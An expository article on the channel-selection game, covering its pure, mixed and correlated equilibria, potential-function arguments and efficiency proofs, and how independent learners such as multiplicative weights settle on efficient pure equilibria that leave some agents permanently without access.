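# How independent learners divide scarce channels: convergence to efficient pure equilibria, and who is left without access

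## The channel-selection game and its three kinds of equilibrium

If two radios transmit on the same frequency at once, their signals interfere and neither message arrives, but if both hold back, the frequency goes unused. The channel-selection game models this problem. In each round, several agents choose among a few channels, and a channel carries a message only when exactly one agent uses it. To fill every channel without collisions, agents in identical positions have to behave differently, and when agents outnumber channels, some have to stay quiet. Simple learning rules that each agent runs independently usually lead to such an arrangement, but the same agents then get a channel every round and the others never get access.

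### Two radios and one channel

The smallest version of the game has two agents and one channel. Each round, each agent either transmits or stays quiet, without knowing the other's choice. An agent that transmits alone earns 1, and an agent that stays quiet earns 0. If both transmit, each loses c, the collision cost, which represents the energy spent on a message nobody receives. The first number in each cell of the payoff table is agent 1's payoff.

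| | Agent 2 quiet | Agent 2 transmits |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 quiet** | 0, 0 | 0, 1 |
| **Agent 1 transmits** | 1, 0 | −c, −c |

In a pure Nash equilibrium, each agent plays a definite action and none gains by switching alone. This game has two such equilibria, one where only agent 1 transmits and one where only agent 2 does. The quiet agent would be better off in the other equilibrium, but it cannot get there alone, because if it starts transmitting while the other agent continues, it gets −c instead of 0.

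Agents who know the two equilibria still don't know which one to play. In their tutorial *Game Theory in Wireless Networks*, Felegyhazi and Hubaux (2006) analyse nearly the same table under the name "Multiple Access Game" and point out that each player may transmit in the hope that the other will yield. If both do so, they collide, and a collision is not an equilibrium.

Agents can also randomise. A mixed strategy assigns a probability to each action, and a mixed Nash equilibrium is a combination of such strategies, with each agent randomising independently, from which no agent gains by switching alone. John Nash proved in 1950 that every finite game has at least one equilibrium if mixed strategies count. To find the one in which both radios randomise, suppose that agent 2 transmits with probability q. Agent 1's expected payoff from transmitting is then

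(1 − q)·1 − q·c = 1 − q(1 + c),

and its payoff from staying quiet is 0. If the first number is positive, agent 1 should always transmit, and if it is negative, never. Agent 1 is willing to randomise only when the two actions pay the same, which requires q = 1/(1 + c). The game is symmetric, so the same holds with the roles reversed. Each agent transmits with probability 1/(1 + c), and each expects 0, since at that probability both of its actions are worth 0.

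As expected, agents transmit less often as the collision penalty c rises, from half the time at c = 1 to a quarter of the time at c = 3. *Decentralized Anti-coordination Through Multi-agent Learning* (Cigler and Faltings, 2013) mistakenly gives 1/(c + 1) as the probability of staying quiet, which would make agents transmit more as c rises. The two versions coincide at c = 1. A companion paper, *Symmetric Subgame-Perfect Equilibria in Resource Allocation* (Cigler and Faltings, 2014), correctly gives it as the probability of transmitting. Felegyhazi and Hubaux reach the same result from slightly different payoffs. They charge a fee t for every transmission, successful or not, and find that each player transmits with probability 1 − t. Dividing their payoffs by 1 − t gives the table above, with c = t/(1 − t), and 1 − t becomes 1/(1 + c).

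With c = 1, the channel is silent in a quarter of rounds, messages collide in another quarter, and a message gets through in the remaining half. The total gains from successful messages equal the total losses from collisions.

### Four agents and two channels

The general game has N agents and C identical channels, with N at least C. In each round, every agent picks one channel or stays quiet. An agent alone on its channel earns 1, agents that collide each lose c, and a quiet agent gets 0. Cigler and Faltings assume that every agent always has something to send and that all transmissions in a round start together and last equally long, so they never partly overlap. The running example has N = 4, C = 2 and c = 1.

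In a pure equilibrium of this example, one agent holds channel 1, another holds channel 2, and two stay quiet. Any of the four agents can hold channel 1 and any of the other three can hold channel 2, so there are 12 such equilibria, or N!/(N − C)! in general. No agent gains by switching alone. A holder that goes quiet gets 0 instead of 1, a holder that jumps to the other channel collides and gets −1, and a quiet agent that starts transmitting also gets −1. The game has no other pure equilibria. It is a congestion game, meaning that the payoff from a resource depends only on how many agents use it. Such games have a potential function, whose value changes by the same amount as an agent's payoff when that agent switches alone, and this guarantees that a pure equilibrium exists.

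All 12 pure equilibria are efficient, meaning that the total payoff is as high as the game permits, which is 2 per round, one for each channel. Throughput, the share of channel slots that carry a successful transmission, is 100%. Two agents receive the entire payoff, and the other two get no access.

The symmetric mixed equilibrium, in which all four agents randomise independently with the same probabilities, follows from the same indifference argument. Let x be the probability that an agent uses a particular channel in a given round. A transmission on that channel succeeds if none of the other three agents is there, which happens with probability (1 − x)³. Transmitting has to be worth exactly as much as silence:

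Solving (1 − x)³·1 − [1 − (1 − x)³]·1 = 0 gives (1 − x)³ = 1/2, so x = 1 − 2^(−1/3) ≈ 0.206.

Each agent therefore transmits on one channel or the other in about 41% of rounds, half of its transmissions collide, and its expected payoff is 0. A given channel carries a successful transmission when exactly one of the four agents uses it, which happens with probability 4 × 0.206 × 1/2, or about 41%. The channel is empty in about 40% of rounds and has a collision in the other 19%.

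For N agents, the condition becomes (1 − x)^(N−1) = c/(1 + c), which agrees with the general formula in Cigler and Faltings's 2014 paper. At c = 1, equilibrium throughput falls from 50% with two agents to 41% with four, and approaches 35% as the number of agents grows. For comparison, ALOHA, an early radio protocol in which stations transmit at random, reaches at most 1/e, or about 37%.

In this equilibrium, four agents with two working channels get nothing on average, although they could all do better by transmitting less often. If each used each channel with probability 0.1, a transmission would succeed 73% of the time and every agent would expect about 0.09 per round. But a transmission would then be worth about 0.46, so any single agent would do better to transmit in every round. Agents have a reason to transmit more as long as a transmission is worth more than silence, so the equilibrium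 lies where the extra collisions cancel the whole gain.

(Very cheap collisions are an exception. In this example, if c is below 1/7, all four agents transmit in every round on a random channel and expect slightly more than 0. There are also lopsided mixed equilibria, for instance one in which agent 1 holds channel 1 for good while the other three randomise over channel 2.)

All four agents have an expected payoff of 0 in the mixed equilibrium, the same payoff that an agent without access gets in a pure equilibrium. Judged by payoffs alone, moving from the mixed equilibrium to any of the 12 pure ones therefore makes two agents better off and nobody worse off. Any objection to the pure equilibria must be about how they divide the two units available each round, since two of the four agents never receive any.

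### A lottery that everyone obeys

The third kind of equilibrium gives up the assumption that agents randomise independently. Aumann (1974), in *Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies*, introduced the idea, and Rosenthal gave it the name "correlated equilibrium" in the same year. In the usual formulation, a mediator draws a joint plan from a known probability distribution and privately tells each agent its own part. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if no agent gains by disobeying while the others obey. Written out, with p for the distribution and uᵢ for agent i's payoff, the condition is that for every agent i, every recommended action a and every alternative b,

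Σ p(a, others)·[uᵢ(a, others) − uᵢ(b, others)] ≥ 0,

where the sum runs over everything the other agents might have been told to do. Every Nash equilibrium satisfies the condition, and so does any lottery over Nash equilibria. Hartline (2026), in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, states the difference in terms of distributions: Nash equilibrium requires the agents' actions to be statistically independent, while correlated equilibrium permits any joint distribution that passes the obedience test.

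*'Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies'* (Forges and Ray, 2024) works through one of Aumann's own examples, which shows how much this can matter. The game has two players with three actions each, and its best Nash equilibrium gives each player a payoff of 14/3, or about 4.67. A device then draws A, B or C with equal probability. Player 1 learns only whether the draw was A, and player 2 learns only whether it was C. With suitable strategies, each a best response to the other, both players have an expected payoff of 5, which no lottery over the game's Nash equilibria can give them both.

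Correlation can't raise the total payoff in the channel-selection game, because the pure equilibria already produce the largest possible total, but it can divide that total equally in expectation. Suppose the mediator in the running example draws one of the 12 pure equilibria uniformly at random and tells each agent its part. An agent told to use channel 1 can infer that nobody else will use it, so it earns 1 by obeying and at most 0 otherwise. An agent told to stay quiet can infer that both channels are busy, so it would lose 1 by transmitting. Every agent therefore obeys. Each agent has a channel in 6 of the 12 equilibria, so its expected payoff is 1/2.

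| Running example | One pure equilibrium | Symmetric mixed equilibrium | Fair lottery over the 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Throughput | 100% | 41% | 100% |
| Total payoff per round | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Expected payoff per agent | 1 for two agents, 0 for two | 0 | 1/2 |

The pure equilibria are efficient but unequal, while agents in the symmetric mixed equilibrium all expect the same payoff but waste some of the channel capacity. A lottery over the pure equilibria is efficient and gives every agent the same expected payoff, but the agents can play it only if they all observe a common signal.

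A random number that everyone can see is not enough to coordinate identical, anonymous agents in a single round, as Cigler and Faltings explain in the 2014 paper. Such agents all follow the same rule, so they respond to the number in the same way. They need private messages or some feature that tells them apart. Building in a difference beforehand does not reliably work either. If a factory programs half of its wireless sensors to transmit in odd slots and half in even slots, two sensors picked at random are about as likely to clash every time as to avoid each other. Repetition can solve the problem because agents with different histories can behave differently, and they can learn to attach their own meanings to a common random signal.

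### Where the game occurs

Most of this literature is motivated by radio access. Amjad, Chatterjee and Zou (2015), in *Coexistence in Heterogeneous Spectrum Through Distributed Correlated Equilibrium in Cognitive Radio Networks*, model neighbouring networks that compete for television frequencies left idle by their licence holders. In their variant of the game, channels vary in quality, a collision yields 0 rather than a loss, and networks cannot stay quiet. With two networks and two channels worth 2 and 1, the mixed equilibrium has each network choose the better channel with probability 2/3, which leaves the other indifferent between the two channels. They therefore collide on the better channel 4/9 of the time.

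The same structure appears wherever a resource works for one user and fails for two, such as a parking space or a server that can run only one job at a time. On a single-lane bridge, two drivers who enter from opposite ends both have to back out. Drivers often avoid this because they can see who arrived first, so they don't need a mediator to decide who crosses.

Many congestion problems are not all-or-nothing in this way. Two cars on the same road slow each other down, but both arrive. Suppose that a channel in the running example splits its capacity equally among its users, with no penalty for sharing. If two agents settle on each channel, each gets 1/2. An agent that moved would share with two others and get only 1/3, so this is a pure equilibrium, and it is both efficient and equal. The conflict between efficiency and equality therefore comes from exclusive use combined with a shortage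 of channels, not from congestion alone.

Cigler and Faltings discuss two related games in their 2013 paper. In the minority game, an odd number of agents choose between two options, and those on the less popular side earn 1. Its pure equilibria leave the majority with nothing, much as those of the channel-selection game leave some agents without a channel. In a dispersion game, agents want to be where few others are and do not care which of the spread-out arrangements results, so fairness is not an issue.

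### Learning to play it

Equilibrium concepts describe where play could settle, but they don't explain how agents get there. This matters especially in this game because nobody has assigned the roles. An independent learner is an agent that updates its behaviour from its own observations, without communicating with other agents or knowing their payoffs.

Hartline distinguishes two standard cases for what such an agent observes. Under full-information feedback, the agent learns after each round what payoff each of its actions would have given. Under bandit feedback (named after slot machines, or "one-armed bandits"), it learns only the payoff of the action it took. Suppose that agents 1 and 2 hold the two channels and agent 3 stays quiet. With full information, agent 3 learns that transmitting on either channel would have given it a payoff of −1. With bandit feedback, it sees only its own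 payoff of 0, which it would have received whether the channels were busy or free. To find out more, it has to transmit and risk a collision.

Full information requires only that an agent know which channels the others occupied, not who they are or what they want. Cigler and Faltings (2013) assume an intermediate level of information, in which an agent that transmits learns whether it succeeded, and a quiet agent may listen to one channel and learn whether it was free.

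"Convergence" also has more than one meaning in results about learning in games. Convergence of play means that the agents' current strategies settle down. Many theorems establish only that averages over time settle down, which *Strong Convergence to Mixed Equilibria in Fictitious Play* (2015) calls weak convergence. In Matching Pennies, one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ. *Learning in games via reinforcement and regularization* (2014) shows that strategies in this game can circle the equilibrium without approaching it, while their time average converges to it.

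The two-radio game with c = 1 shows what averages can hide. Here are three ways of playing it:

- Both agents flip a fair coin each round, as in the mixed equilibrium. Each expects 0.
- Each agent responds to what the other did in the previous round. If both start quiet, both transmit next, collide, both go quiet, and so on without end. No message ever gets through, and each loses 1/2 per round on average.
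- The agents take turns. Every round succeeds, and each earns 1/2 per round.

In all three cases, each agent transmits half the time, so the individual averages match the mixed equilibrium and don't show whether the channel works. Records of joint play are more informative. Turn-taking produces the same joint frequencies as the fair lottery, which is a correlated equilibrium, while the lockstep pattern does not produce a correlated equilibrium of any kind. The general theorems that Hartline reviews concern joint frequencies, for agents that come to have no regret about their past actions. They do not require any agent's play to stop changing. *Doubly Optimal No-Regret Learning in Monotone Games* (2023) lists this among the caveats to the general result, and notes that convergence of actual play to a Nash equilibrium requires particular games and careful design.

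Convergence of play is often the better guarantee for efficiency, but it can be the worse one for agents without a channel. Once play settles on a pure equilibrium with more agents than channels, the same agents transmit in every later round. Under turn-taking, every agent gets access because play never settles on a single joint choice.

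## Why every pure equilibrium of this game uses all the channels

In all 12 pure equilibria of the running example, two messages get through per round. Some games have no pure equilibrium, and others have pure equilibria that are bad for everyone. Robert Rosenthal proved in 1973 that every congestion game has a pure equilibrium, and that agents always reach one if they switch one at a time, each to improve its own payoff. A separate argument, which requires a penalty for collisions, shows that every pure equilibrium of the channel-selection game uses every channel.

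### Rosenthal's potential

Take the simplest kind of congestion game, in which each agent picks one resource and resource r pays S_r(m) to each of its users when it has m of them. The channel-selection game fits this description if silence counts as one more resource, which pays 0 however many agents choose it. Rosenthal's potential adds up, for every resource, the payoffs at each load from 1 to the current load n_r:

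Φ = Σ_r [S_r(1) + S_r(2) + … + S_r(n_r)].

Suppose the agents arrive one after another, and each records the payoff it gets from its resource on arrival. Φ is the sum of these recorded payoffs. Later arrivals may reduce earlier agents' payoffs, but Φ still counts the original values, so it generally differs from the agents' total payoff.

Now let one agent move from resource a to resource b. The sum for a loses its last term, S_a(n_a), which is what the agent was earning. The sum for b gains the term S_b(n_b + 1), which is what the agent earns now. No other term changes, so

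ΔΦ = S_b(n_b + 1) − S_a(n_a),

and this is the switcher's own gain or loss. Every profitable switch therefore raises Φ. Since there are only finitely many joint choices and none can recur while Φ keeps rising, the switching has to stop. It can stop only at a pure equilibrium. Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley named this the finite improvement property.

The argument also covers agents that use several resources at once, such as drivers whose routes consist of many roads. *The Complexity of Pure Nash Equilibria* (Fabrikant, Papadimitriou and Talwar, 2004) gives a short proof. Only the number of users on a road matters, not the order in which they arrive, so we can treat the driver who switches routes as the last to arrive on every road they use. The only terms that change are then the delays that this driver no longer incurs and the delays they newly incur.

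Monderer and Shapley (1996) proved a converse. If a finite game has a function that changes by exactly the switcher's gain, then relabeling its actions as sets of resources gives a congestion game with the same payoffs. Michou, Kontalexi and Fotakis (2026), in *Last-Iterate Equilibrium Learning in Symmetric Congestion Games under Semi-Bandit Feedback*, state the result as an equivalence, that finite exact potential games are precisely the games isomorphic to congestion games. Fabrikant and colleagues point out that switching must also stop in any finite game with a function that increases whenever the switcher gains, even if not by the same amount, and many more games have such a function.

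### From four colliding agents to two successful ones

In the channel-selection game, an empty channel contributes 0 to the potential, and a channel with k ≥ 1 users contributes 1 − (k − 1)c. Silent agents contribute nothing. Suppose that c = 1 and that all four agents in the running example start on channel 1, then switch one at a time.

| Move | Users of channel 1 | Users of channel 2 | Quiet agents | Potential | Total payoff |
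|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 4 | 0 | 0 | −2 | −4 |
| One agent moves to channel 2 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| One agent leaves channel 1 and goes quiet | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Another does the same | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The first mover's payoff goes from −1 to 1, and the potential rises by 2. The next two movers each go from −1 to 0, and each move raises the potential by 1. The last move raises the total payoff by 3 because the agent that leaves also ends the collision for the agent that stays. The potential does not include the staying agent's gain.

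The agents are identical, so the order of moves decides who gets access. The first agent to move holds channel 2, the one that never moved holds channel 1, and the two that gave way later have no channel.

Paths in this game are short because only a few kinds of move are profitable. A colliding agent gains c by going quiet and 1 + c by moving to an empty channel, and a quiet agent gains 1 by taking an empty channel. No agent profits from entering an occupied channel, and an agent alone on its channel can't gain by moving. So each agent goes quiet at most once, every occupied channel keeps at least one user, and every empty channel fills at most once. From any starting point there are at most N + C − 2 profitable moves, which is four in the running example.

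### The efficiency proof

A potential can have many local maxima, some much worse than others, so Rosenthal's argument doesn't establish how good the equilibrium at the end of the path is. For this game, a direct argument shows that every pure equilibrium uses all the channels. Assume that c is above 0 and that N is at least C, and consider any pure equilibrium.

No channel has two or more users. If one did, each of them would be getting −c and could get 0 by going quiet.

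No channel is empty either. Every channel has at most one user, so if one were empty, at most C − 1 agents would be transmitting. With N at least C, some agent would be quiet and could earn 1 by taking the empty channel.

Every channel therefore has exactly one user, and the total payoff is C. No joint choice gives a higher total, since a channel yields 1 with a single user and 0 or less otherwise. The potential is also at its maximum, C, so the game has no lower local maximum where agents could get stuck.

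The equilibrium is also strict, because any agent that switches alone does worse. A holder loses its payoff of 1, and a quiet agent drops from 0 to −c. This matters because strict equilibria attract certain learners even when those learners observe only their own payoffs.

(If there are fewer agents than channels, each still gets a channel to itself in every pure equilibrium. But a holder can then move to a spare channel without loss, so the equilibrium is not strict.)

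Both halves of the result depend on the fact that an agent entering an occupied channel destroys the other user's payoff and also suffers a loss itself, so its own interest keeps it out. Most of the ways the result can fail involve changes to the game that weaken the link between harming another user and losing payoff oneself.

### Free collisions

Suppose c = 0, so that a failed transmission and silence both have a payoff of 0. In the running example, if two agents transmit on each channel, all four collide in every round and get 0. An agent that goes quiet still gets 0, and so does one that moves to the other channel, because it collides there too. No agent gains by deviating, so this is a pure equilibrium with zero throughput.

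With c = 0, every joint choice that uses both channels is a pure equilibrium. Of these 50 equilibria, the original 12 are efficient, 32 have a success on one channel and a collision on the other, and 6 have collisions on both. The potential equals 2 in all 50, so it no longer distinguishes the efficient equilibria from the inefficient ones. With any positive c, the 38 inefficient ones are no longer equilibria.

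Free collisions also weaken the efficient equilibria. A left-out agent gets 0 whether it stays quiet or transmits on a channel that another agent holds, so it has no reason to prefer either. If it transmits, the holder's payoff falls from 1 to 0, and the holder then has no strict reason to keep transmitting or to stop. A very small positive c gives left-out agents a correspondingly small incentive to stay out.

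### Channels that are worth more to some agents than to others

Suppose that agent 1 values a message on channel 1 at 2 and on channel 2 at 1, perhaps because of local noise, while agent 2 has the opposite values. If each holds the channel it values less, the total payoff is 2, although swapping would give 4. Neither agent can switch alone without colliding with the other, so this assignment is a strict equilibrium. The loss in total payoff can be much larger when agents outnumber channels, since an agent that values a channel at 1 may hold it while one that values it at 100 stays quiet. Throughput is still 100% in these equilibria because every channel carries messages.

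When payoffs differ between agents, Rosenthal's potential usually no longer exists either. In *Congestion Games with Player-Specific Payoff Functions*, Milchtaich (1996) studied games in which each agent uses one resource and has its own payoff function, with the only condition being that more users never make a resource better. He proved that a pure equilibrium always exists by adding agents one at a time and showing that the adjustments after each arrival must end. But if all the agents are present from the start and switch one at a time to their best option, they can cycle without reaching an equilibrium.

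His example has three agents and three channels, and the agents cannot stay silent. Each agent has a favourite channel, a second choice and a channel that is practically useless to it. An agent gets 2/3 when alone on its favourite and 1/3 when alone on its second choice. It gets −1/6 when it shares its second choice with one other agent, and −1/3 when it shares its favourite. An agent crowded on its favourite therefore moves to its second choice even if another agent is already there, and so crowds an agent whose favourite that channel is. After six such moves, all the agents are back where they started. The game has pure equilibria, in which all three agents are alone on their favourites or all three are alone on their second choices, but this sequence of moves never reaches them.

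The cycle depends on agents being willing to enter occupied channels. It disappears if agents can stay silent for a payoff of 0, because sharing a channel has a negative payoff. The same reasoning applies to the channel-selection game with agent-specific values. An agent never gains by entering an occupied channel, so a profitable switch never hurts anyone else, and each switch raises the total payoff until the switching stops. The total may then still be well below the maximum, as in the example of the unwanted channels.

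Milchtaich also showed that cycles can be avoided in the wider class, because from any starting point some sequence of best replies reaches an equilibrium within r·n(n + 1)/2 moves, where n is the number of agents and r the number of resources. With four agents and three resources (two channels and silence), the limit is 30 moves. If the next agent to move is chosen at random, and every agent who could gain has some minimum probability of being chosen, play reaches an equilibrium with probability 1.

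Under two further generalisations, a pure equilibrium may not exist. The first lets agents differ in how much congestion they cause. Milchtaich gives an example with three agents in a circle, where each does best to choose the opposite of what the agent before it chose, which all three can't do at once. The second lets agents with different delay functions choose routes through a network rather than single resources. According to *Complexity of pure nash equilibria in player-specific network congestion games*, deciding whether such a game has a pure equilibrium is NP-complete, even with two agents.

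### Shared capacity and distant neighbours

Some channels divide their capacity among users instead of failing. Wijewardena and Neely (2024) model this case in *Multi-Player Resource-Sharing Games with Fair Reward Allocation*, where the users of each resource split its reward equally. Their examples include radios that take turns within a channel's time slots or divide its frequency band. Agents still use all the channels when the channels are identical, as the four agents who settled two to a channel did, but unequal capacities can leave a channel idle. If channel 1 has a capacity of 4 and channel 2 a capacity of 0.9, the only pure equilibrium has all four agents on channel 1, where each gets 1 and would get only 0.9 by moving. Channel 2 is then idle, and the agents get 4 units out of a possible 4.9.

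Efficiency can also fail when only nearby radios interfere with one another. Suppose three radios in a row share one channel, and the middle one interferes with both ends, but the ends don't interfere with each other. Two messages get through if both ends transmit, but it is also a strict equilibrium for only the middle radio to transmit, and then only one gets through. This difference grows with more radios around the middle one.

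How much this matters in practice depends on the layout. In *Distributed Spectrum Access with Spatial Reuse*, Chen and Huang (2012) study a related game in which each user picks a channel and contends for it with a fixed probability. They show that this game has a potential when utility is the logarithm of throughput, although games with neighbour-only congestion and arbitrary payoffs need not have the finite improvement property. In their simulations, the equilibria their algorithms reached were less than 8% below the centrally computed optimum.

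### How congestion games in general compare

In most congestion games, agents keep making choices that harm one another because switching would leave them worse off themselves. Say two drivers choose between a long road that always takes 2.1 hours and a short road that takes one hour for each car on it. Both take the short road and spend 2 hours each, or 4 hours in total. If one of them took the long road, the total would fall to 3.1 hours, but that driver would lose 6 minutes while the other saved an hour.

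Elias Koutsoupias and Christos Papadimitriou began to measure such losses in 1999. The price of anarchy is the cost of the worst equilibrium divided by the cost of the best possible outcome; for payoffs, the ratio is inverted. In the drivers' game it is 4/3.1, or about 1.29. In 2005, Christodoulou and Koutsoupias and, independently, Awerbuch, Azar and Epstein proved that if every road's delay grows linearly with traffic, the total delay in a pure equilibrium is at most 2.5 times the minimum. Losses can be far greater with arbitrary cost functions. In *Fast and Compact*, Ieong, McGrew and colleagues (2005) report games with n agents and k resources in which best replies lead to an equilibrium that costs on the order of nk times the optimum, unless the agents start in a good equilibrium.

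For pure equilibria of the channel-selection game with c above 0, the price of anarchy is 1, the lowest possible value. For mixed equilibria, no finite ratio bounds the loss, because the symmetric one in the running example has a total payoff of 0 although a total of 2 is possible. How well the agents use the channels therefore depends heavily on whether their learning rules lead them to a pure equilibrium.

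Finding a pure equilibrium can also be hard in the general case, even though one always exists. Fabrikant and colleagues proved that the task is PLS-complete. PLS ("polynomial local search") is a class of problems in which the goal is to find a solution that has no better neighbour. A computer can quickly check whether a solution has a better neighbour, but the search may take an enormous number of steps. A PLS-complete problem is as hard as any in the class, and no known algorithm solves such problems quickly in all cases.

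The simplest part of the proof turns a logic puzzle into a congestion game. In the puzzle, each variable is set to true or false, and there is a penalty w for each group of three variables that all have the same value. Each variable becomes an agent. For every group it belongs to, the agent uses one resource if it is "true" and a twin resource if it is "false". A resource carries no penalty for one or two users, but a penalty of w for each user when there are three. An agent therefore gains by switching exactly when flipping its variable lowers the total penalty, so a pure equilibrium is an assignment that no single flip improves. Researchers already knew that finding such an assignment is PLS-complete. It also follows that some games have starting points from which even the shortest path of profitable switches to an equilibrium is exponentially long.

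*Inapproximability of pure Nash equilibria* shows that it is also hard to find an approximate equilibrium, in which no agent can cut its cost by more than a given factor. Finding a mixed equilibrium belongs to a smaller class, the overlap of PLS with PPAD, the class that contains the search for Nash equilibria in general. *Settling the complexity of Nash equilibrium in congestion games* (Babichenko and Rubinstein, 2020) shows that the problem is complete for that overlap. The search is easier when all agents travel between the same two points of a network, a case in which Fabrikant and colleagues find a pure equilibrium in polynomial time.

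The difficulty comes from the combinations of resources that agents can choose. Ieong and colleagues prove that when each of n agents uses just one of k resources and all face the same costs, profitable switches end after at most n²k moves. They replace each cost by its rank among all the costs in the game, which keeps the same switches profitable. There are at most nk different costs, so no rank exceeds nk. The potential built from these ranks is a whole number no greater than n²k, and every profitable switch lowers it by at least 1. With four agents and three resources, counting silence as a resource, the bound is 48 moves. The maximum in the running example is four, because very few moves are profitable there.

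### When everyone moves at once

Rosenthal's argument that agents reach equilibrium depends on their switching one at a time. Nobody coordinates independent learners in this way, which is why the two radios that each responded to the other's last move kept switching at the same time. Palaiopanos, Panageas and Piliouras (2017) describe the same problem in *Multiplicative Weights Update with Constant Step-Size in Congestion Games*, where two agents start on the same one of two roads and keep switching together to the empty one.

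The running example behaves in the same way. If all four agents are on channel 1, any one of them could raise its payoff from −1 to 1 by moving to channel 2 alone, which would raise the potential from −2 to 0. If all four move at once, they collide on channel 2, and the payoffs and the potential stay the same. In the next round they all return to channel 1. Each agent loses 1 in every round, although it could have had 0 by never transmitting. Simultaneous moves can even lower the potential. If four quiet agents all try channel 1, each expecting to gain 1, the potential drops from 0 to −2.

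Learners that react more slowly can still cycle. *On the Fictitious Play and Channel Selection Games* (Perlaza, Tembine and colleagues, 2010) considers transmitters that respond to how often the others have used each channel, not just to the latest round. Because the game has a potential, these frequencies converge to an equilibrium. But with two transmitters and two channels, actual play can alternate forever between two joint choices, leaving both transmitters worse off than in the game's worst equilibrium. Palaiopanos and colleagues prove that one version of multiplicative weights, which shifts probability gradually towards better actions, can also cycle if its steps are too large.

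Random timing is enough to stop the agents from moving in lockstep. Suppose that each agent that could gain by switching does so with probability 1/2 and otherwise repeats its last action. When all four are on channel 1, exactly one of them moves with probability 1/4, which raises the potential. From any joint choice, the agents can reach a pure equilibrium in at most four single moves, and there is always some chance that they make those moves one by one. The equilibria are strict, so no agent switches after reaching one, and play settles on one of the 12 pure equilibria with probability 1.

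## Learners that know what each channel would have paid

Agents that jump straight to their best reply need random timing so that they don't all switch at once. Agents can instead keep a probability for each action and gradually shift probability towards the actions with higher payoffs. Multiplicative weights, the best-known rule of this type, needs full-information feedback, which means that after each round an agent must know the payoff it would have received from staying silent and from using each channel.

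### How multiplicative weights works

The rule uses costs, so let the cost of an action be 1 minus its payoff. With c = 1, a successful transmission costs 0, silence costs 1 and a collision costs 2. An agent starts with some positive probability on every action, and after each round it changes each probability p to

p(t + 1) = p(t) · (1 − ε·cost) / (1 − ε·average cost).

Here "cost" is what the action would have cost in that round, and "average cost" is the mean over all the agent's actions, weighted by its current probabilities. An action becomes more likely if its cost was below average and less likely if it was above. The denominator makes the probabilities sum to 1. The step size ε sets how strongly the agent reacts, and it must be small enough that 1 − ε·cost stays positive, which means ε < 1/2 when c = 1.

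In an example with one channel, two agents and ε = 0.1, agent 1 transmits with probability 0.5. If agent 2 was quiet this round, transmitting would have cost agent 1 0 and the average cost was 0.5, so agent 1's probability rises to 0.5/0.95, or about 0.526. If agent 2 transmitted, transmitting would have cost agent 1 2 and the average cost was 1.5, so the probability falls to 0.5 × 0.8/0.85, or about 0.471.

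Subtracting p(t) from both sides of the rule gives the change in one round:

p(t + 1) − p(t) = ε · p(t) · (average cost − cost) / (1 − ε·average cost).

For very small steps the denominator is close to 1. If we measure time in units of 1/ε rounds and let ε shrink to zero, we get the replicator equation,

dp/dt = p · (average cost − cost) = p · (payoff − average payoff).

Biologists use the same equation to describe how the share of a population with a given trait changes, where payoff is reproductive success. Falniowski and Mertikopoulos, in *On the Discrete-Time Origins of the Replicator Dynamics*, derive it from three models: competing genotypes, people who copy others with higher payoffs, and an exponential version of multiplicative weights. The genotype model is the linear rule above.

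### Why two learners leave the mixed equilibrium

Let two agents on one channel transmit with probabilities x and y, and suppose for now that each learns what its actions pay on average against the other's current probability. Transmitting pays agent 1 an average of 1 − (1 + c)y, and silence pays 0. The replicator equation becomes

x′ = x(1 − x)(1 − (1 + c)y),
y′ = y(1 − y)(1 − (1 + c)x).

Both right-hand sides are zero at the mixed equilibrium, where x = y = 1/(1 + c). To see what happens nearby, let x be a little above that value, by an amount a, and y by an amount b. Dropping products of small numbers leaves

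a′ = −k·b and b′ = −k·a, with k = c/(1 + c).

Adding the two equations gives (a + b)′ = −k(a + b), and subtracting them gives (a − b)′ = k(a − b). So if both agents transmit too often, both cut back and their shared error decays, but if one transmits slightly more than the other, the gap grows exponentially. The mixed equilibrium is therefore a saddle, with eigenvalues −k and +k.

The agent that transmits more often makes the channel less attractive to the other. The other then transmits less, which makes the channel more attractive to the first. Eventually one agent always transmits and the other never does. In this two-agent game, the agent with the higher initial probability of transmitting always ends up with the channel, however small its lead. With c = 1 and ε = 0.1, a gap of 0.001 between the two probabilities near the mixed equilibrium grows to 0.5 in about 115 rounds.

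The potential shows the same pattern. Its expected value is x + y − (1 + c)xy, which at c = 1 equals 0.5 at the mixed equilibrium and 1 at either pure one. If both agents raise or lower their probability by 0.1, the potential falls to 0.48. If one raises it by 0.1 and the other lowers it by 0.1, the potential rises to 0.52. Michou and colleagues find that in every symmetric congestion game whose costs rise strictly with the number of users, the potential always improves when agents become less alike. To make learners settle at the symmetric mixed equilibrium anyway, they add a penalty that pulls each agent towards the average of all agents.

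In the running example, with four agents and two channels, each agent has two free probabilities, so the state can move away from the symmetric mixed equilibrium in eight independent directions. Deviations grow in the six directions that make agents differ from one another, and die out in the two that change all four agents in the same way. They grow fastest, at a rate of about 0.26, when some agents lean towards channel 1 and others towards channel 2. Differences in how likely agents are to transmit at all grow at a rate of about 0.15.

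All of this assumes that x and y differ at the start. If they are equal, both agents compute the same update and the values stay equal. With small steps, deterministic learners with the same program and starting point therefore converge to the mixed equilibrium.

Identical agents can diverge because they draw their actions at random. Suppose two agents each transmit with probability 0.5 and learn only the payoff each of their actions would have had against the other's actual choice. Half the time, only one transmits. That agent learns that the channel was free and raises its probability of transmitting to 0.526, while the other learns that the channel was busy and lowers its probability to 0.471. On average the gap then widens, so luck in the early rounds can decide who holds the channel.

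### Weakly stable equilibria

Kleinberg, Piliouras and Tardos (2009), in *Multiplicative Updates Outperform Generic No-Regret Learning in Congestion Games*, extended this analysis to all congestion games. They proved that if every agent's step size is small enough, play converges to a set of equilibria they call weakly stable. The step sizes may differ between agents.

Panageas and Piliouras (2014) restate the definition of a weakly stable equilibrium in *Average Case Performance of Replicator Dynamics in Potential Games*. An equilibrium is weakly stable if, whenever one agent that randomises is made to play one of its actions for certain, every other agent that randomises stays indifferent among the actions it was using. The two radios' mixed equilibrium fails this test. If agent 2 transmits for certain, agent 1 gets 0 from staying silent and −c from transmitting, so it is no longer indifferent.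 Every pure equilibrium passes because no agent randomises.

Kleinberg and colleagues also proved a partial converse, that if the costs of each resource are drawn independently at random, every weakly stable equilibrium is pure with probability 1. Multiplicative weights therefore leads to a pure equilibrium in almost all congestion games.

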